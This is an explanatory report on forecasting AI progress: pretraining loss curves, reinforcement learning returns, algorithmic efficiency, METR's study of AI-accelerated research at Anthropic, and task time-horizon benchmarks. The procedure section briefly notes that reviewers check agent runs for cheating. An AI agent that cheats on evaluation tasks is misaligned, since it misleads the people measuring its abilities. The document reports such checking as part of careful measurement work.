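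For a model like Chinchilla, the two fits differ by only about 2%, which is too little to matter to someone planning the next model, but they differ greatly far beyond the experiments. The central case of the Direct Approach, which needs a reducible loss of 0.0055, requires roughly 10³⁴ FLOP and two quintillion tokens with the original constants, but about 10³² FLOP and 13 quadrillion tokens with the corrected ones. The lower token count is within the range of data that Epoch AI thought might be available by 2030.

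Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on the economics of AI scaling, points out that halving a model's error takes a million times as much compute. His figure follows from the 2020 law, which sets no minimum on the loss. If tenfold compute cuts the whole loss by 11%, halving it takes about 2²⁰ times as much. The figures of 91 and 49 are for halving only the part of the loss that training can remove. On either measure, a large increase in compute produces a small fall in loss, so the value of scaling depends on how much that small fall improves the model.

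### Which abilities appear at which loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the pretraining loss (which he calls log-perplexity) of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures this loss on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. The table adds the typical probability that each model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

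| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that the groundbreaking results began once the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Compared with GPT-4, that is a gain of seven percentage points of probability per token, which seems small for the change from a chatbot to a research mathematician. Pachocki says it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted where on OpenAI's graph each ability would appear.

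Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026. The best internal model in November had reached 0.732, so at that rate OpenAI would enter the range around early 2027. Forecasters of transformative AI also need to know whether the model will be able to run a laboratory or a company, which they cannot infer from the date.

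### Are new abilities really sudden?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities arrive suddenly as models grow. That year Jason Wei and colleagues at Google collected tasks, such as multi-digit addition, on which small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. If a ten-token answer earns a mark only when every token is right, and the model gets each token right independently, its chance of earning the mark is its accuracy per token raised to the tenth power. Raising that accuracy from 80% to 95% therefore raises the expected score from about 11% to about 60%.

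| Accuracy per token | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a test gives credit only if every step of an answer is correct, a model whose accuracy on each step improves steadily from 50% to 80% seems to have learned almost nothing before its score rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit instead, most of these jumps became smooth curves.

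This explains many of the jumps, but they remain a problem for forecasters because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. For example, a single false step invalidates a proof, so to predict when a model will produce a correct one, a forecaster would need to know how reliable each step is, how many steps the proof takes and how often the model catches its own mistakes. In *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Schaeffer's paper, one commenter repeated a similar, older complaint that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard collection of text.

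Forecasting works better for tests on which small models already score above chance. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming exercises. Researchers later used small models to predict how models of 7 and 13 billion parameters would score on eight tests. Their predictions came within two points on four tests and missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four.

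Loss is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lowest perplexity is not always the most accurate. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 90% nine times and 0.1% once. Model B gives it 55% eight times and 30% twice. Model A is right more often, but its loss is higher (0.79 versus 0.72) because confident mistakes raise loss sharply.

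### How far to trust OpenAI's curve

Pachocki gives four caveats about loss as a measure of progress. Companies use different test data and training data, so outsiders cannot compare their figures directly. Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also leaves out improvements made after pretraining, above all chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Finally, nobody knows how much loss a perfect predictor would still have.

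The gain in effective compute implied by a fall in loss depends heavily on the floor, which is unknown. Between GPT-4 and the model that began solving open problems, OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76. If the floor is 0.3, the reducible part fell by a quarter, which the corrected exponents equate to about five times more effective compute. If the floor is 0.6, the reducible part fell by almost half, equivalent to about 40 times more. These figures are only illustrative, because the exponents come from general text, not OpenAI's code. Pachocki expects that, as models approach the floor, smaller falls in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence.

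Ord was concerned that the shape of OpenAI's graph, which is nearly flat for three years and then drops steeply, might be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Later models may also have trained on code that more closely resembles OpenAI's sample, which would lower their loss without making them more capable in general.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could have flattened the early part. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected the older figures. If the new one cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the same total error is spread over fewer tokens, and the error per token rises by about 5%. A real improvement from 0.91 to 0.86 would then look like no improvement.

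Anthropic's data gives some reassurance about the later part. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve, measured on different data and in different units. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025. Between April and November 2026 it fell nearly two and a half times as fast, from 0.250 to 0.225, counting a model that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic's progress in pretraining therefore also sped up in 2026, but by much less than the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain found at OpenAI.

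### Three years at almost the same loss

Between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025), OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed, yet its models went from writing passable code to matching professionals on many realistic job tasks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) uses OpenAI's own figures to show how poorly loss tracked the gains in ability. The scores in the table are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

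| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points in 11 months with practically no change in loss. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by 27 points in 19 months while the loss fell by 0.141. By this comparison, OpenAI's models improved faster when the loss barely changed than when it fell. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, but they are enough to refute the idea that ability depends on pretraining loss alone. The scores of three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also rose, from 130 to 133 to 140.5, although all three had a loss of 0.279.

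*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. For example, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, because OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length. It still scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, which had a higher loss and also lacked that training. Better pretraining therefore helped, but less than reinforcement learning did.

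Training compute is an even less reliable guide to capability when training methods differ. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, under a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4 in 2025. This is consistent with scaling laws, which describe what happens when a developer adds compute and changes nothing else.

### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add

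OpenAI turned the pretrained model behind GPT-4o into o1 using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics questions. For each of many problems, the model writes out a chain of reasoning and gives an answer. If the answer is right, the training program adjusts the model to make that kind of reasoning more likely. Models trained this way learn to check their work, go back when they find a mistake and try other approaches.

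They also become able to use more inference compute. Earlier models tended to accumulate errors or drift off the subject when they reasoned for long, so extra time helped little. A model that can correct itself keeps improving its answer for much longer. Pretraining loss doesn't capture any of this, because it is measured without letting the model reason before it predicts each token.

The early gains were large. In 2023, GPT-4 did slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates can mostly answer only in their own field. In 2024, o1 scored 70%, about as well as the experts. Three months later, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that earlier models almost always failed to solve. Models have since proved results that had been open for decades.

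### The dispute over returns

Whether developers can keep improving models this way depends on how fast the cost rises. Ord argued for pessimism in several essays. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, he examined the graphs companies used to advertise reasoning models. Accuracy rises in a straight line, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so between about 20% and 80% accuracy, each additional percentage point multiplies the cost by the same factor.

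In a typical case, 100 times more inference compute raises a model's score on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each factor of ten. Ord found that the line on OpenAI's graph for reinforcement learning was only half as steep. At that rate, the same 60-point gain would take 10,000 times more compute in the reinforcement learning stage of training.

Ord also gave a reason to expect poor returns. During pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts. During reinforcement learning on checkable problems, it may generate tens of thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. He estimated that this cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million.

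The gains had nevertheless required little extra compute, because reinforcement learning started as a small share of a training run's total. Once it takes up half, making it ten times larger multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expected the easy gains to end when reinforcement learning reached the scale of pretraining. Gains from longer reasoning also require extra compute each time the model is run.

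According to a comment under *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, the recent acceleration might come from reinforcement learning catching up with the scale of pretraining, as it nearly had for Grok 4. If so, the acceleration was a one-time gain that moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

However, the amount of information in a training signal is a poor measure of what a model learns from it. One bit about whether a long proof is correct may be worth more than thousands of bits about which word comes next in a forum post. Pretraining has also always had logarithmic returns, yet it took models from incoherent paragraphs to GPT-4. Finally, a percentage score on a fixed test cannot rise above 100, so it doesn't show how much harder a problem a better model can solve.

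Later data favours the optimists on how long the gains would last. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and compared how well each predicted later results. For three of the measures, two separate straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A one-time gain would have produced the jump but not the faster improvement after it.

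That finding has two weaknesses. First, the three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. The fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Second, companies began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning within the same few months, so the curves cannot separate their effects.

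The timing is also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in its index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1, and finds that the best score rose 90% faster after that. In late 2026, the blogger Nostalgebraist split the trend by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and each has been close to constant since. He suggests that both companies may have sped up when they began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, that change gives a company a one-time but lasting increase in its rate of progress.

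Ord's argument about cost became harder to judge in 2026 because pretraining began to improve quickly again. METR found that OpenAI's capability scores had accelerated much less than the fall in its models' loss. Reinforcement learning may have been contributing less per year than it had in 2024 and 2025, but the finding could equally mean that the same fall in loss does not always raise capability scores by the same amount. Companies have not published enough about their spending on each stage of training to show which explanation is right. Ord may well be right about the cost of improving models through reinforcement learning alone, but it did not follow that AI progress would slow down, since developers could improve other parts of the process.

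### What became of the wall

In late 2024 several news organisations reported that OpenAI and its competitors were getting less than they had hoped from larger models. In a January 2025 policy paper, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) wrote of growing evidence that the pretraining paradigm "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to reasoning at inference time instead.

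The prediction that AI would hit a wall and stop improving failed almost immediately. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and capability scores rose faster over the next two years than over the previous two. Caputo described a shift from pretraining to reasoning rather than a halt, and his description fit the following year well.

As a claim about pretraining, it held up better for a while. When GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, OpenAI called it its largest model yet, but its loss was only 0.028 below GPT-4o's. The floor on loss must be below 0.732, since an OpenAI model has reached that loss. Even if the floor is just below that, the corrected exponents imply that GPT-4.5's improvement corresponds to less than a threefold increase in effective compute. That is a small gain for a model of its size, and people who heard about it inside the company had reason to be disappointed.

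Claims that the straight lines of the scaling laws were bending rested on weaker evidence. Lang pointed out in *Leon Lang's Shortform* that the bend might only reflect the floor, the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. If a model has a loss of 1.9 and the floor is 1.8, halving the reducible part lowers the total by less than 3%. On a logarithmic graph of total loss, the line therefore flattens as models approach the floor, even if the reducible part is still falling exactly as the law predicts. Subtracting the floor would straighten the line, but that requires knowing the floor's value.

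Starting with GPT-5.3 in early 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell further in nine months than it had in the previous three years. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. It fixed its problems, then applied two years of accumulated research to a much larger supply of chips. If that is right, the earlier slow progress reflected one company's difficulties rather than a limit of the method, though AI's own contribution to research may also have helped speed up the later gains. Either way, a forecaster who had extended OpenAI's trend from 2022 to 2025 would have expected a loss of 0.76 in about 2032.

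## How much of the progress comes from something other than compute?

Projecting effective compute means predicting the gains from better methods and data as well as the supply of chips, and these gains are harder to observe. They are usually estimated at threefold a year, which is about two thirds of the fivefold annual growth in training compute when both are measured in orders of magnitude. In 2026 METR found signs that progress at one leading company had become much faster, mainly because AI was helping with the research.

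### Old and new methods at the same score

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a score and comparing how much compute an old and a new method need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in 2020. They trained later networks to match AlexNet's 2012 score on a standard collection of photographs. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra started from this figure and underestimated later progress.

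The rate of efficiency improvement depends on the task. A 44-fold gain in seven years is about 1.7-fold a year. But Hernandez and Brown also found that a translation model matched one from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a gain of almost fourfold a year.

Few people retrain old language models, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated the rate from the published results of more than 200 models. It used a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of text counts for more every year:

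Loss = E + A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, a and b are the yearly gains, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the Chinchilla formula. The compute required to reach a fixed loss falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year. In the best fit, it halved every eight months, which is nearly a threefold fall each year. The 95% range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

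This method can't easily separate the effects of better techniques from those of greater scale, because newer models are usually larger too. It also misses improvements that don't lower the loss, such as training models to reason at length.

### Savings that grow with the training run

Earlier estimates implied that language-model methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, and they estimated from other studies that the rest contributed less than another factor of ten. That left a factor of more than 200 to explain.

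Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The researchers trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, and older networks called LSTMs at several sizes. The transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew, and extrapolating this difference to the largest runs could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold.

A hypothetical example shows how such a difference affects the measurements. Suppose an old and a new method perform equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and beyond this point each tenfold increase in compute improves the new method as much as a 12.6-fold increase improves the old one.

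| Compute with the new method (FLOP) | Compute with the old method for the same loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | Twofold |
| 10²¹ | 4 × 10²¹ | Fourfold |
| 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ | Eightfold |
| 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 16-fold |

Every row uses the same new method. A company that keeps enlarging its training runs will therefore record algorithmic progress year after year from an invention it made long ago, while a company that stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP will record none. The result also depends on which old method the researcher chooses for comparison. At the top of the range, it also depends on how that old method would have performed at a scale where nobody used it.

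*Algorithmic progress in language models* had tested for this kind of effect and found it negligible. The controlled experiments are better evidence because they compare the two designs directly. But they are small and rely on a long extrapolation, and most of the effect comes from a single design change in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues found that many other innovations depended little on scale, so it is unclear how much of the progress since 2023 depends on it.

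The usual definition of effective compute multiplies training compute by one efficiency factor, which assumes that the factor is the same at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is an index of ability, A is the quality of the algorithms, and T is training compute. If A is 10 and T is 2, then C is 4. Raising A to 1,000 leaves C at 4, while raising T to 10 takes C to 100. If reality worked this way, automated researchers could invent far better methods and their employer would gain little until it had built more computers. The same paper gives a milder explanation of the evidence. Researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected large runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for a different kind of method.

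*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a leading company may keep its innovations secret, or find some that work only with its own models and hardware. An industry-wide rate estimated from published models would then miss part of the progress at the companies that forecasts are mostly about.

### Does research need compute too?

Much AI research consists of experiments in which researchers train models with and without a new idea and compare the results. If the idea helps only at large scale, the experiment has to be large too. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a shortage of chips could therefore delay the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

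This becomes more important as AI takes over research work, because a company could then increase its research labour much faster than its stock of chips. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits total output, while if it is above 1, plenty of one input largely makes up for a lack of the other. The table shows how much research output would grow if labour increased while compute for experiments stayed fixed, assuming both start with equal weight.

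| Increase in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 2.0-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |

Without new chips, automated researchers could speed up progress enormously if the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute (σ) is 2, but they could at most double output if it is 0.5.

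In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between researchers and compute as relative prices changed from 2014 to 2024. In their basic version, compute and labour were substitutes. They were strong complements in another version, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models and so become more expensive even while chips become cheaper.

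One reasonable change of assumption therefore reversed the answer. The data are also limited. They cover four companies, with rough estimates of their staff and chips, and the analysis assumes that each company spent its budget in the best way. In those years compute grew faster than the number of researchers, whereas automation would make labour grow faster than compute, so even a good estimate from that decade might not hold for a hundredfold increase in labour. The first speed-ups from AI don't settle the matter either, because the three columns of the table are nearly equal for a doubling.

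Thomas Kwa of METR used the middle case, σ = 1, to work out what Anthropic's figures on code imply.

1. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024.
2. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, each researcher's output rises by 8^0.5, or 2.8 times.
3. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that the pace of AI research grows roughly as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Leaving out the growth of compute, 2.8 times the labour gives 1.8 times the pace.

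By the same formula, AI would have to make researchers 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research. Kwa found that the result of step 2 hardly depends on how well coding can replace other research work, but it does depend on how useful the code is. In an early METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines of code per task. Dividing eight by that figure lowers the result of step 2 to about 2.1 and the result of step 3 to 1.5. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and researchers may also be writing a lot of code they hardly need.

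### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR later examined the results of the research itself for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, the efficiency of methods, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to increase a great deal to produce one.

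METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, that progress would have taken about two years instead of one. An earlier estimate, in the documentation for Anthropic's model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

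The interval allows only for statistical error. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its data and method. METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and its overall judgement is that progress on well-specified tasks is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

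METR is confident that faster growth of training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute still matters, because Anthropic kept adding more of it, and this presumably accounts for much of the earlier rate of progress. METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without that assistance.

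Part of the case for AI's role is that the scores began to rise faster around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Staff also told METR that AI had sped up their work, one of them because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* that, in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had said of an earlier model. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. AI was still acting mainly as an assistant and could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.

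METR also looked for anything that would stop further progress within 12 months, such as a lack of data, better algorithms, or compute for training or experiments. It saw no sign of a serious bottleneck, but its view changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in the conclusion.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details are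 commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. One sceptic, cited in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), wrote that the report "is missing too much". METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also depends on companies for access, which some critics think weakens it as a check on Anthropic.

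The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress must be twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and that AI must be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth of compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in August that the acceleration was below a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. METR got 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, according to Luisa Rodriguez of the non-profit 80,000 Hours. The errors in METR's estimate are too large to distinguish that figure from 2.

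### Other explanations of the 2026 acceleration

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Anthropic's model Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump. Setting that jump aside, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before, according to Rodriguez. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) fitted a jump and a new slope together and got a slope 1.63 times the old one. Both estimates still show some acceleration, but on either one, compute explains more of the rise in scores than METR's headline suggests. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. He may be right, but readers can't check that evidence.

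Another rival explanation involves neither compute nor AI assistance. Nostalgebraist suggests that reinforcement learning for reasoning sped up Anthropic in late 2025, as it had OpenAI in 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with the speedup at OpenAI, because agents were not yet good enough. And if agents had since doubled the pace of improvement a second time, the best models in the industry should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, which they are not.

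METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. Its case for AI rests more on what has happened since. Rodriguez writes that a research breakthrough or a burst of hiring could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The comparison with OpenAI weakens that argument, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted and began without much help from agents. Evidence about individual parts of the research would help distinguish the two explanations, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

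A comparison with other companies is also ambiguous. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result when he tested it on public data, but he says the test convinced him.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its pretraining loss in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and "only in a smaller part to automation", though it adds that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. This doesn't contradict METR's 80%, which is about benchmark scores at Anthropic, and those also depend on reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. But it is a reason not to apply the 80% to the whole industry. OpenAI,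 like Anthropic, has published little of the evidence needed to check its account.

OpenAI's Pachocki thinks the larger change could still be ahead. Simple ideas in machine learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and he thinks AI could conceivably find many of them for improving pretraining as soon as 2027, much as OpenAI's models suddenly began to solve open problems in mathematics. Such ideas would directly lower the compute requirement, unless they only help in much larger runs.

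### Dates that are too late and dates that are too early

A simple calculation shows how fast methods would have to improve to account for METR's result. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Doubling that pace, in orders of magnitude, means 225-fold growth a year (15 × 15). If training compute still grows fivefold, methods have to improve 45-fold a year instead of threefold. If the pace increases by a factor of 1.4 instead of doubling, they have to improve ninefold.

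In orders of magnitude, 45-fold a year is about three and a half times the old threefold pace of improvement. If AI labour caused most of the increase, compute and labour can hardly be complements as strong as in the σ = 0.5 column, where output at most doubles. The alternative is that a point on the index no longer corresponds to the same amount of effective compute. Either way, forecasters should not extrapolate the threefold rate as a constant.

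The next table uses the earlier example, in which the requirement is six orders of magnitude away at the end of 2026, compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and better methods add another 0.3 a year.

| What happens | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Both rates stay constant | End of 2032 |
| Total progress is 1.4 times as fast | Spring 2031 |
| Total progress is twice as fast | End of 2029 |
| Compute growth falls to 0.2 after 2029, and methods keep their pace | End of 2035 |
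| Compute growth falls to 0.2 after 2029, and methods slow in proportion | Mid 2040 |

A forecast that counts only compute and a steady gain from methods can therefore predict transformative AI several years too late. Before METR's study, the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* had already argued that the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 came without faster growth in the cost of compute, so AI's abilities depend less on compute than people had believed. Its best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 and 2027. Anthropic's scores have so far risen faster instead, and several forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR published its study.

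The same forecast can also be far too early. Compute growth slows equally in the last two rows, but the date is four and a half years later if progress in methods slows too. The model of Whitfill and colleagues implies that this progress would slow in proportion to compute growth, and savings that grow with scale would contribute to the slowdown. METR's evidence covers one company for one year in which compute was still growing quickly, so it cannot show whether AI researchers would maintain their pace once the supply of chips fell behind their needs.

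## Do rising test scores show that transformative AI is near?

AI is getting better very quickly at well-defined work on a computer, and test scores are good evidence of that. They are weaker evidence of when AI will transform the economy, because most tests leave out the ill-defined, social and physical work that the economy also depends on. Forecasters rely mainly on two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

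### Measuring tasks in human hours

A time horizon puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a person needs to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates.
2. An AI agent, a model equipped with software tools, attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
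3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

The curve has the form

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply a k of about 0.58, at which the model would complete about 30% of 20-hour tasks.

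The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

### How fast the horizon is growing

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. METR (2026) still found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but only 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

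Some of that speed came from the choice of tasks. On the old set of tasks, the doubling times for the two recent periods were 165 and 109 days. The new tasks cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

METR changed the tasks again in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended ones for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

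| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
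| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About a working week | – |

The intervals widen because METR has few tasks that the newest models fail, and without failures it can't tell where the curve bends down. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the human times for the rest are estimates. METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake, described in March 2026, that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurements "extremely noisy".

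Fast growth reduces the effect of this noise on forecasts, as it does for errors in the compute requirement. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lower end, but at one doubling every 3.6 months, growth by a factor of 13 takes only about 13 months.

### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of test. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single level of ability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness, which is how quickly scores rise with ability. It then finds the values that best fit all the known results. This lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, and keep measuring progress after any one benchmark becomes too easy. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

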